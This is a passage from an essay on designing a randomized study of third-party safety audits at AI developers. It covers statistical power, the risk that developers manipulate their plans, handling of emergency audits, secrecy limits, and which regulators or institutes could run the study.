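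S measures how unevenly the audited and unaudited areas are spread across companies. If every company has half its areas audited, S is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ. If the draw picks whole companies, S is the number of areas per company (10 here) and the design effect is 1 + 9ρ. The smallest detectable effect is proportional to the square root of the design effect. The table gives the smallest detectable effect in standard deviations of effort per area.

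| ρ | Five areas audited at all six companies | All ten areas audited at three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.70 |

Correlation between areas in the same company makes the study more precise when the draw picks areas within each company, because the company's circumstances affect both groups and cancel out. It makes the study less precise when the draw picks whole companies. If the areas were perfectly correlated, ten would give no more information than one, and the figure for whole companies would return to 2.3.

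A study that samples whole groups can need many more participants than one that samples individuals. *Improving hand hygiene of young children with a digital intervention* assumed 30 children per day-care centre and a correlation of 0.102 between children in the same centre. The design effect was 1 + 29 × 0.102, or about 4, so the trial needed 123 children instead of 31.

Researchers benefit from the correlation only if they compare areas within each company instead of pooling all 60. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* calculates that ignoring such groups cuts a trial's power from 80% to about 68% when the correlation is 0.25. A pilot could roughly estimate the correlation (ρ) for safety work, as *Comparing methods to estimate treatment effects on a continuous outcome* recommends for medical trials.

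Measuring effort before the audit may help even more. Suppose ρ is 0.3, and an area's earlier effort and its sealed plan together predict 64% of the remaining variation. The smallest detectable effect then falls by 40%, from about 6 staff-months per area to 3.6.

Randomly choosing which five of ten areas to audit at each company means that a permutation test is no longer limited by the small number of companies. Each company has 252 possible draws, which gives about 256 trillion combinations across six companies. The added precision applies only to the comparison between areas, and any estimate of the effect on companies' total effort is still based on only six companies.

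### Objections and the cost of answering them

A developer can pad its plan with work it doesn't expect to do, so that later work looks planned and audits look unnecessary, or leave out work it has already approved to make voluntary audits look effective. The best protection is to make developers deposit their plans before areas are drawn for audit. Padding then affects audited and unaudited areas equally on average, so it doesn't bias the comparison of staff-months between them. It can still distort the split between new and accelerated work, and the estimate for total effort. To limit this, the third party can check a random sample of planned items against budget approvals and look for approved projects missing from the plan. It would need access to financial records, which managers would have to spend time finding.

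The study can take the most urgent areas out of the lottery and send auditors to them immediately, because auditing serious risks can't wait nine months. Removing two areas at each developer leaves 24 areas in each group and raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.72 to 0.81 standard deviations. More importantly, the result no longer covers the areas where audits may matter most.

If a serious problem emerges in an area still waiting for its audit, auditors should examine the area at once. Researchers should still count it in the waiting group, because moving it would concentrate troubled areas in the audited group. If 6 of the 30 waiting areas have emergency audits, the gap in audit rates between the groups falls from 100 percentage points to 80, and the smallest detectable effect per audit rises by a quarter, to 0.90.

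Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of agent monitoring, agent permissions and model alignment, which would leave less room to delay audits. A study could keep the continuous assessment and randomly assign additional in-depth reviews. It would then measure the effect of deeper auditing, but not the effect of auditing compared with none.

Secrecy already limits what evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring staff embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would rule out using one measurement team for all six companies.

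The study could instead use a separate team at each developer, all with the same training and rules. Each team would release only staff-month totals for ten areas with coded names. If one team is stricter than another, it will be equally strict with the audited and unaudited areas at its company, so most of the difference should cancel out. However, outsiders couldn't check the classifications, and readers might get only an average for the six companies.

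Roadmaps become outdated when conditions change quickly. Anthropic rewrote its goal for ambitious security research twice within eleven weeks of setting it in February 2026. The second time, it postponed one part from May to September to free resources for other security work. In October it retired a goal on keeping models in line with their published principles. It had already stopped one of the planned checks, which had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

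Developers could deposit a new plan every quarter, and researchers could classify work against the latest plan from before each area's audit. This would take more staff time. Later plans would also include work that earlier audits had prompted, so long-run estimates must still use the original plan as the baseline. Researchers can also use unaudited areas to measure how quickly plans become outdated. If developers drop 30% of planned items there and 35% in audited areas, the audits could explain only the 5-percentage-point difference.

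### Who could run it

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a multi-month audit based mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more. At that price, two rounds at six developers would cost at least $12 million, plus the cost of measuring outcomes. The study would cost much less if researchers chose at random among audits that someone already planned to pay for, much as the federal study of workplace safety used OSHA's existing inspections.

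| Organiser | What it could choose at random | Access it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Areas for detailed follow-up | Sealed plans, staffing records and budgets, by legal power or consent |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI | Safeguards to test in depth, and when | Company records as well as models, by agreement with each developer |
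| Auditors under the Illinois law | Requirements to review in extra depth | Payroll and project records from before the audit, and permission to share totals |

A regulator has the best chance of including every developer, but companies may distort records that could lead to a penalty. Having a separate body hold the plans and measure the outcomes could reduce this problem. Government institutes already work with several developers and don't enforce the law, so companies may be more open with them. However, any company could withdraw from a voluntary study, and losing one of the six companies would remove ten areas from the study.

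Under the Illinois law, auditors could check every requirement at every large developer and choose at random which ones to review in more depth. Developers may hire different auditors, so the state or a research group would have to coordinate the random selection and make sure everyone uses the same definitions.

Evaluators already inside the companies could also contribute, though their current access may not be enough. Reuters reports that METR has roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams, except that it cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. A study of safety effort does not need customer data or model architecture, but without privileged information its totals might omit work that lawyers direct after an incident. Risk assessment staff may not see payroll or budgets, so METR might have to negotiate separately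 for those records.
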